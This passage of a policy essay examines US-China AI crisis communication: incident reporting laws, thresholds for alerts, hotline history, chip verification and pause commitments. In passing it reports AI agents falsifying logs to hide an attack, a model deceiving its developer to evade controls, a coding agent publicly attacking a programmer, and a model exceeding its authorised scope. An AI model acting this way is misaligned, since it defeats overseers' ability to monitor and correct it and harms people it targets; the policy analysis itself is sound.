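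Governments can fill some of these gaps by also taking reports from cloud companies, users and victims. American pesticide regulation works this way because farm workers, doctors and poison control centres each see different parts of the harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) covers the pesticide industry along with nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

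The next step is domestic reporting rules. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim found reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI only in the EU, California, China and South Korea. The duties in the EU, California and China differ a good deal.

| Jurisdiction | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
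| California | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger |
| China | Providers of generative AI report illegal content to the government | No fixed number of hours or days |

The EU's AI Act also contains a reporting duty for makers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in medical devices, but the EU has postponed most of its rules for these systems until December 2027 or later. The Chinese duty concerns what a model writes more than what it does, which may be why Casper and colleagues counted China as having no duty to report AI incidents. A separate Chinese rule on cyberattacks is more useful here. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious attack, whether or not AI was involved.

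Gomez and colleagues criticise the European and Californian laws for mostly requiring a report only after harm occurs. In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights does not count as a critical safety incident unless it leads to death, injury or property damage. One exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so that exception might have been the only reason for OpenAI to report it under the Californian law. According to VOA, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

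California also does not conduct foreign policy, and the US federal government, which does, has no comparable law. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that bills on the subject have stalled in Congress and that the White House accord sets no reporting deadlines. A federal task force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator. The Chinese government can put more pressure on companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies. Many of China's best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models.

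Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Karson and Koh accept that poor domestic information could cause confusion, but they would start work on the channel now because both tasks take time and AI will keep advancing in the meantime. The two positions are compatible if the governments work on both tasks at once. Until the domestic rules exist, American officials will depend on companies volunteering what they know, as OpenAI did in July.

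Wei and Heim found that in other industries, one reporting system rarely serves both to punish companies and to learn from their mistakes, because people who expect a fine stay quiet. Aviation therefore has separate systems. Airlines must report certain accidents to the regulator, while NASA runs the confidential system created after the 1974 crash and cannot penalise the people who use it. The confidential system has received more than two million reports. American regulators copied it for railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined.

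Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be as willing as airlines to report incidents, because AI companies compete fiercely and already resist sharing technical information. But a reporting rule that covered only disasters would miss most of the evidence about safety problems. In one hospital study, less than 1 per cent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 per cent caused no harm.

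Companies also exploit vague rules. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Where states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13 per cent. Wei and Heim suggest that companies could send a short report soon after discovering a serious AI incident and add details later. This would also suit an international channel, since the other government needs a warning long before anyone has finished investigating. But their study covers only American industries and leaves out attacks by outsiders on AI systems, which may need more secrecy.

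### Deciding what to tell the other country

Officials who receive a report need a threshold for passing it to the other side. If the threshold is too low, the other side will receive hundreds of trivial notices and stop reading them carefully. But if it is too high, an office may send its first real message in the middle of a disaster.

The proposals differ on which AI incidents to cover. Karson and Koh would include any distinct event in which an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission, which would cover many more events.

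Gomez and colleagues have worked out the most detailed procedure so far, for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Officials go through eight criteria:

1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Do existing rules exclude the subject, as they may for military systems?
3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights get out, or did its developer lose control of it?
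4. Does the event share a cause with earlier incidents, so that officials should assess them together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require more than one country?
7. Has irreversible damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near-miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The procedure has three possible outcomes. *Escalate* means that countries need to coordinate, *alert* means that they should share information or offer help, and *discard* means that no international response is needed. An event that meets the third criterion leads to escalation at once, even if nobody has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues borrowed this idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. For other events, escalation requires severe harm that crosses borders, and a near-miss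 usually leads to an alert.

They tried the procedure on ten incidents. Five led to escalation: an espionage campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude, mass production of sexualised fake images with the Grok chatbot, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two led to alerts: an exposed database at Moltbook (a platform for AI agents) and a coding agent's public attack on a programmer for rejecting its work. They discarded an alleged ricin plot, the use of AI to choose military targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

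The procedure worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. The two cases of gradual harm, the fake images and the psychological harm, needed more judgement. Neither reached the required severity in any single category, so the assessors had to consider many small harms together. Gomez and colleagues tested their own procedure on incidents they had picked, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

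The first two criteria could cause trouble for a channel between Washington and Beijing. The ricin case did not qualify because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and nobody will have confirmed it in the first hours of most emergencies. Excluding military systems could leave out the accidents most likely to be mistaken for an attack. Gomez and colleagues would escalate the espionage case immediately, but Karson and Koh want to keep clearly hostile acts by a state out of the channel, and a government is unlikely to use an incident channel to report its own spying.

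Numerical thresholds would leave less to judgement. An EU rule for financial companies uses figures such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours. California's law defines a catastrophe partly as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. But officials cannot apply such figures on the first morning, before anyone has measured the harm. A short list of events that always require a notice would be quicker to use. It might include the theft of model weights, a developer's loss of control over an AI agent, and any AI incident involving nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks both leaders should be told quickly about incidents of this last kind.

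### Sending the notice and getting an answer

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, details of who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert had not been made public. Karson and Koh propose that the State Department lead on the American side, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact with frontier developers. On the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Each side needs both a diplomatic office and one with technical expertise, because diplomats have the authority to speak for their governments but often do not understand the technology.

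Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts most. Godek and Elmgren propose civilian and military subgroups, with industry representatives taking part, and would adapt the existing defence hotlines for accidents involving military AI. Their plan covers more of the likely emergencies but depends partly on military contacts, which China has been quickest to suspend.

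In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests a more modest beginning. The relevant agencies would designate emergency contact points, which could later grow into something more formal. The idea suits governments that still lack technical staff. Delo puts the American testing centre's budget at $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

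The notice could be short, covering when the event began, which systems it affected, which model was involved (if known), and what the sender has done so far. Karson and Koh would limit it to technical facts, excluding accusations and intelligence. Confirming receipt should not commit the other side to anything, so that a duty officer can do it without asking a minister.

An official who receives an alarming call also needs a way to check who is speaking. Shoker and colleagues warned in 2023 that people might soon hold live conversations with faked voices or faces. A written message with a prearranged code would help.

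A recipient may still suspect that a genuine notice is a lie. If the American government reports that a runaway agent has entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing may wonder whether the agent is really a spying tool that has been discovered. Xiao worries that governments will have little time or information to tell a technical failure from an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other. Practice might help a little. Karson and Koh want the offices to exchange routine technical information between emergencies, so that each learns how the other writes and how reliable its messages have been.

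### Crisis lines in use and out of use

The superpowers first used the Moscow hotline in a major crisis on 5 June 1967, when Israel and its Arab neighbours went to war. Kosygin sent the first message, and he and Johnson exchanged about twenty over the next six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and Johnson sent aircraft towards it from a carrier. He told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. Two days later Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. Johnson replied, but also moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

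Other uses achieved less. When Soviet troops went into Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter protested over the hotline. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, and the troops stayed for nine years. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a channel for cyber incidents, which the two countries had set up in 2013, to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. It received a noncommittal answer. In both cases the message arrived, but the other government had already chosen its policy.

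The American lines to Beijing have a worse record. Karson and Koh report that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The same happened on 1 April 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people on board. China held them for eleven days while diplomats negotiated the wording of an American letter of regret.

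The two countries already had an agreement meant for such encounters. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, their officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They did not hold a special meeting about the collision until September 2001, five months later. The talks have also been hampered by a dispute that safety rules cannot settle, over whether American forces may gather intelligence close to the Chinese coast. China cancelled the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024. Both sides keep returning to the talks, but the talks were useless for communication during the collision and unavailable after Pelosi's visit.

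After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the defence line, but the Chinese military did not connect him, according to Kimmel. China's defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Researchers cited by Shoker and colleagues offered deeper explanations. One was that the Chinese military thinks such lines put it at a disadvantage and make provocative American behaviour seem normal. Another was that Chinese officers' first concern is avoiding blame for a mistake or for bringing bad news to their superiors.

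The equipment may also matter. The Moscow hotline carried written messages to machines that staff watched day and night and tested every hour, so the recipient could learn what the sender wanted without first agreeing to talk. The defence line with Beijing carries telephone calls, and Karson and Koh note that each call requires 48 hours' notice. A written message would probably not have changed Chinese policy over the balloon, but somebody would at least have received Austin's explanation.

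The subject of the dispute seems to matter more. In 1967 neither superpower had started the war, and each wanted to know whether the other would join it. In 1999, 2001 and 2023 the United States and China were arguing over blame and sovereignty, so answering a call meant facing an accusation or appearing to accept an explanation. The reported success of 2020 fits this pattern, because the Chinese military feared an American attack and the American caller offered reassurance. But these are only the publicly known cases, and the Soviet Union and China may simply have had different habits.

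If the pattern holds, an AI channel would work best for accidents and for attacks by criminals, whom neither government wants to protect. It would be least reliable when one government already believes the other is to blame.

### The first day of an attack on a hospital network

Suppose the computers fail at a network of hospitals in southern China at eight o'clock on a winter morning, when it is seven the previous evening in Washington. Surgeons postpone operations, and ambulances take patients elsewhere. The hospitals report the attack within the hour. By half past ten, investigators suspect an AI agent, because the intruder reads error messages and changes its methods within seconds. The intruder is working through rented servers in several countries, including some in Virginia. Nobody knows who started it or whether anyone intended to attack a hospital.

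If there is a working channel, a Chinese official sends a written notice at eleven. It gives the times and the server addresses, accuses nobody, and asks whether the Americans have seen anything similar. A duty officer in Washington confirms receipt ten minutes later and calls CAISI, whose staff contact the major developers and the company that owns the servers in Virginia. Early in the Beijing afternoon, one developer finds an account whose activity matches the times. It closes the account at 2.40, and at three Washington tells Beijing that the account is closed, that the customer used a stolen credit card, and that nobody has identified him. When China's leaders meet that evening, they can compare the American explanation with whatever their own security services suspect.

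Without a channel, the same investigators find the same American addresses and report them to their superiors. The foreign ministry calls the American embassy, where nobody can explain them. If the military requests a call on the defence line, it may have to wait until the third day. In the United States, the developer's staff notice strange activity, but its lawyers see no clear duty to tell the federal government, and even California's law may allow 15 days to report it. By evening, people on Chinese social media are discussing the incident and mentioning Virginia. China's leaders might wait for more evidence, or they might ban American software or approve a retaliatory cyberattack.

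The two days might differ less than this. Bessent and He Lifeng know each other and might talk even without a channel. A channel would carry much less information if the attacker had used a freely available model, because no developer could find or close his account. And if an American intelligence agency were responsible, CAISI might not know and would pass on a false denial in good faith. Once that came out, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe the next notice.

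But Chinese investigators can test part of the American answer themselves. If the intruder stopped working at 2.40, when the developer closed the account, the American explanation of how the attack was run is probably right, though the timing doesn't prove who was behind it. If the attack continued after that, the account was not the only source, and the investigators can ask the Americans to keep looking.

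## Monitoring, exercises and stopping conditions prepared in advance

Chinese officials could more easily judge the American account of a hospital attack if they had already rehearsed such an emergency with the officials who sent the account. In a table-top exercise, officials work through an invented emergency as news of it arrives in stages. These exercises need no treaty, inspectors or new technology, so two willing governments could probably hold one within months. Monitoring each other's data centres, or promising to stop work when a specified event occurs, requires much more of both governments.

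### Exercises and shared tests

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two of its members make suggestions in comments published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, wants each military to notify the other of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and similar systems, and to share safety lessons afterwards. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposes joint crisis simulations.

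Such exercises teach officials whom to call, how long an answer takes and which phrases the other side misreads. They also show a rival how slowly a ministry reacts and what it mistakes for an attack. Players can hide some of this by not using their real procedures, but then they learn less about how the other government would behave.

Kahl would also have the two militaries exchange their principles and written procedures for testing AI, though not their code. Testing each other's models is harder. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need questions that contain some of the knowledge they want to keep from spreading. A developer who sees the questions beforehand can train the model to pass. But the developer does not want to hand over the model.

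Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration that dealt with this problem on a small scale. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how several organisations could inspect a program together, run it on data that each kept private, and all see the result. Such tests rely on hardware that can keep a computation secret, a feature of recent Nvidia chips. Harack thinks companies and safety institutes could use the method widely now for commercial models, but he would not count on the hardware to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The participants in the demonstration were also on good terms, so it is weak evidence of whether rivals would agree to the same thing.

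A post by China's state broadcaster before the September talks referred to "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Center thought Washington should consult its allies before accepting any such arrangement. Scientists could begin without waiting for those consultations. An international group of experts spent two decades developing and trying out ways to monitor a complete nuclear test ban before governments agreed on one in 1996. AI researchers would need much shorter rounds of testing.

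### Two promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, consider this the most significant result of otherwise modest official talks. The statement is political, with no inspections or penalty for breaking it, and it covers only the decision to use the weapons. Either country may still let AI analyse radar signals or advise its president that an attack has begun. A president with five minutes to act on wrong advice from AI would still meet the commitment, because a human would make the decision.

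The understanding of November 2026 covers more but is less clear. It has no published text, so its scope depends on Bessent's descriptions, which differ. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. If an officer sends a hundred drones to a harbour and their software chooses which ships to sink, the attack meets the second standard because a human started it, but it might not meet the first because the software chose the targets.

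The Chinese account doesn't settle the matter. Xi's remarks on human control, as quoted from Xinhua in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), do not mention military decisions. TechRadar pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

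Either promise would be difficult to check. Kahl notes that an observer can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not. Sun adds that the human role in AI weapons is often only a formality. A foreign visitor could watch an officer approve a strike without learning whether the officer had enough time or information to refuse it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states can verify rules on AI weapons only to a very limited extent today, and expect only limited improvement after five years of serious work.

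The two governments could still make the promises easier to test by publishing a list of decisions that require a person, or by showing each other time-stamped records of human approvals from an exercise. Kahl suggests a narrower pledge for peacetime encounters between American and Chinese forces, under which a person would have to authorise any use of a weapon. The other side could not see who gave the order, but it would notice the shot and could demand an explanation. He also suggests adding to the 2024 statement a promise that neither country will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems.

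### How inspectors could account for AI chips

Verification is more promising for large training runs, because developers need thousands of specialised chips for months to carry one out. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, whereas chips are physical objects that occupy buildings and use a lot of electricity. Most proposals combine the following steps:

1. Each government declares its AI data centres and the number of chips in each.
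2. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leaves.
3. Chip factories report new chips, and inspectors follow them to declared sites.
4. Each data centre records which jobs its chips ran and for how long.
5. Inspectors compare these records with power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust.
6. Both governments search for undeclared sites.

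The fourth and fifth steps work like an audit. A site with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 34 million of those hours, 2 million remain unexplained. A training run that needs 10 million chip-hours cannot have taken place there that month. But five such sites would together have 10 million unexplained chip-hours, just enough for the run, so inspectors have to add up the gaps across a whole country and over many months.

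Governments could carry out some of these steps much sooner than others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, give the following picture:

| Method | How soon | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | As soon as governments admit inspectors | Access to sensitive sites |
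| Protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff | With little preparation | Depends on people's loyalty and honesty |
| Adding secure monitoring devices to existing chips | 1 to 3 years | The devices must resist tampering by a state |
| Making new chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including replacing older chips | Each side must trust the manufacturers |
| Building a data centre that both sides trust | Possibly years of joint work | Either side may suspect hidden flaws in the hardware |

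Inspectors could therefore start counting chips now, but they could not yet prove what the chips had been used for without seeing many secrets. Harack, Trager and their co-authors likewise conclude that states cannot properly verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. The delay matters because of the forecasts of automated AI research. If serious work on the monitoring devices began in December 2026, they would be ready between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, near the start of that range.

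This work can begin without a treaty. Companies could try the devices in their own data centres, and governments could pay experts to break them. Baker and his co-authors stress that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. Progress continues on parts of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, as raw evidence of how the chips were used, but it does not address undeclared chips.

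### Looking for undeclared chips

Governments would have the most trouble with those undeclared chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that Epoch AI had located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large sites, and it could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

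Satellites can help find large data centres, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, draws about ten megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks unusual for a building of that size. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above ten megawatts and missed all four below it. These results hold only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

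A government that wanted to cheat could also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run on 100,000 chips spread over twenty data centres with 5,000 each. Satellites could miss sites that small. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a model of a given ability by a factor of about three a year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today might take 10,000 in two years and 1,000 in four. An agreement that was fairly easy to check when governments signed it could become nearly impossible to check within four years.

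Following chips from the factory is therefore safer than looking for them afterwards. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, or the machines and memory those chips require. Inspectors could watch their factories, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) develops this comparison. Tracking chips this way becomes less reliable as more countries make their own, and Bessent says China is trying to build its own supply.

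A draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would go furthest. Governments would move their AI chips to declared sites where inspectors could watch them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, which no satellite could find. Its precedent for intensive inspection is START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, under which the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. But data centres, unlike missile bases, also run civilian services such as online shops and hospital records.

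### What inspectors would learn besides

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the monitoring it requires can also expose a state's weaknesses. A state will accept limits only if it can see enough of its rival to catch cheating, but it could use what it learns in a war. If even the least intrusive inspections that would catch cheating reveal more than the rival can safely show, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, although both might prefer mutual restraint to a race.

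In *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) applies this trade-off to AI, using two contrasting examples from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is easy to see and has one purpose. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking which one it makes will also see the company's other secrets. An AI data centre has features of both. It is large and uses a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. An inspector checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly the country can assemble computing power or which sites do military work.

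Better technology doesn't necessarily solve this. A government could use AI to look for patterns in the records it receives. Outages might show how reliable the other country's computers are, and a series of harmless reports might reveal when a company plans to release its next model. The government could also keep the records and analyse them again in five years with better tools. Daley fears a vicious circle in which the inspected country provides less information because it fears spying, doubts about compliance grow, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access.

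Cryptography may make more agreements possible. In a scheme Harack describes, a developer's computers produce a short code from the data in a training run. The code does not reveal the data, but even a small change to the data would produce a different code. Later, the developer brings the original data to a data centre that both governments oversee. A program there checks that the data match the code and then tests whether the run followed the rules, and only the verdict leaves the building. This could protect both the developer's secrets and the inspectors' test questions. The governments would still have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept, and the scheme does not help with a run for which nobody produced a code.

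Governments can also ask for less inspection or for weaker commitments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspections to the largest sites, where inspectors might check a few randomly chosen racks of chips for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. Daley's own proposal would weaken the commitments. The United States and China would notify each other before starting any training run above a certain size and accept monitoring of it, but they could make the run as large as they liked. Only an undeclared run would break the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1988, promising notice of missile launches without limiting the number of missiles.

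The purpose is to prevent surprise. A government that knows a rival has begun an unusually large training run has some time to ask questions or prepare its defences, and is less likely to panic over a rumour. The warning has to come during the run, because once the developer has finished and copied the model, there is little left to stop. Such warnings also miss some gains in capability, because developers can get new abilities from an existing model by letting it reason for longer, with no new training run to declare.

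Daley admits that his bargain works only if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. A government that expects the next training run to give it lasting dominance has a strong incentive to hide the run, and cryptography won't remove that incentive. The disagreement about takeoff speed therefore affects even this modest form of monitoring.

### Promises to stop

In an *if-then commitment*, a developer names a danger sign in advance and says what it will do if the sign appears. For example, if tests show that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until certain safeguards are in place, and will stop training stronger models if it cannot provide them. People who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree on such a promise, because it requires little of the developer until the condition is met. In May 2024, sixteen companies,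 including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, made commitments of this kind at a summit in Seoul. They said they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain limits, which each company would choose for itself and could change.

Anthropic had gone further in 2023 by pledging to pause the training of more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It withdrew that pledge in a new policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported the change that month under the headline "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, and it would rarely have one because the best models are often only weeks apart. The new policy therefore allows Anthropic to continue training in a close race, when a developer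 might be tempted to neglect safety.

*The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying at the World Economic Forum that he finds it hard to slow down because geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology "at a similar pace". OpenAI had already allowed for competitive pressure in its April 2025 framework, which says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

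Yet both companies paused some of their work for weeks after the incidents of 2026. Those pauses are weak evidence for if-then commitments, because the companies paused only after embarrassing failures and decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. They also announced their first pauses within two weeks of each other, which limited how much ground either could lose to the other.

OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model is a better test. Reuters reported in August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework, and that it had paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that the model was at that level. Two days later it began a limited release, with the most dangerous cyber abilities restricted to a small group of testers. The commitment led to tighter controls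 when a danger sign named in advance appeared, but it did not keep the product off the market for long. At the end of September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

On this record, close rivals can keep a promise made before a crisis when it requires a short stop to repair a particular fault. Nothing suggests that a company will keep an open-ended promise that might leave it permanently behind. The obvious remedy is a promise to stop only if the others do. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the option of a worldwide pause that everyone can verify, and in July more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for one. Bessent rejected the idea in September, saying, "We can't pause. You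 can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection applies to pausing alone, and it would be much weaker if the US and Chinese governments could each see whether the other had stopped.

A complete stop is easier to check than a limit, because inspectors do not need to know what a chip is computing if they can see that it has no power. But companies use the same chips to serve their customers, and nobody will readily switch off much of the economy's software because of a suspicious test result. Scher and Thiergart describe a compromise in which inspectors restrict the connections between groups of chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would need physical access to the data centres but would not have to read any code, and existing equipment would probably need only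 minor changes.

The two governments would also have to agree on what should trigger a joint pause, who would decide that the trigger had occurred, and what would end the pause. In its post, the Chinese broadcaster asked Washington to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and the Center for American Progress recommended starting with a narrow definition. A plausible first trigger would be a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks outside systems. A company acting alone can rewrite its own policy at any time, but it could make its promise more reliable by giving notice before changing it. The 1963 test ban requires three months' notice of withdrawal.

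The table ranks the tools roughly from least to most demanding. The times are for cases where both governments want the tool. Most entries are estimates because the United States and China have tried few of these tools together.

| Tool | Preparation time | Trust needed | Information exposed | Likely use in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on human control | Weeks | Little, because nobody checks it | Almost none | Small; gives each side a promise to cite |
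| A company's own stopping condition | Weeks to months | None between governments | Test results the company chooses to publish | Good for faults in its own models; doubtful if rivals are gaining |
| Incident channel | Months | Little | That an accident happened, and some technical details | Good for accidents and crime; poor if one government blames the other |
| Table-top exercises | Months | Some | How officials react and decide | Indirect; officials know whom to call |
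| Shared testing methods | Months for written procedures; longer for tests of secret models | Some | Test designs and some weaknesses of models | Moderate; helps both sides interpret a failure |
| Notice of large training runs | About 1 to 3 years with secure devices; sooner with intrusive inspections | Considerable | Timing and size of runs, and possibly more | Good for early warning; little help once a model exists |
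| Verified limits on training | About 2 to 5 years, after agreement on the limits | High | Locations, capacity and use of chips | Shows whether known sites kept to the limits; hidden sites remain a doubt |
| Joint pause on a named condition | Months for a crude shutdown; years for one that spares ordinary services | Highest | Much the same as for verified limits | Potentially the greatest, but the least likely to be ready |
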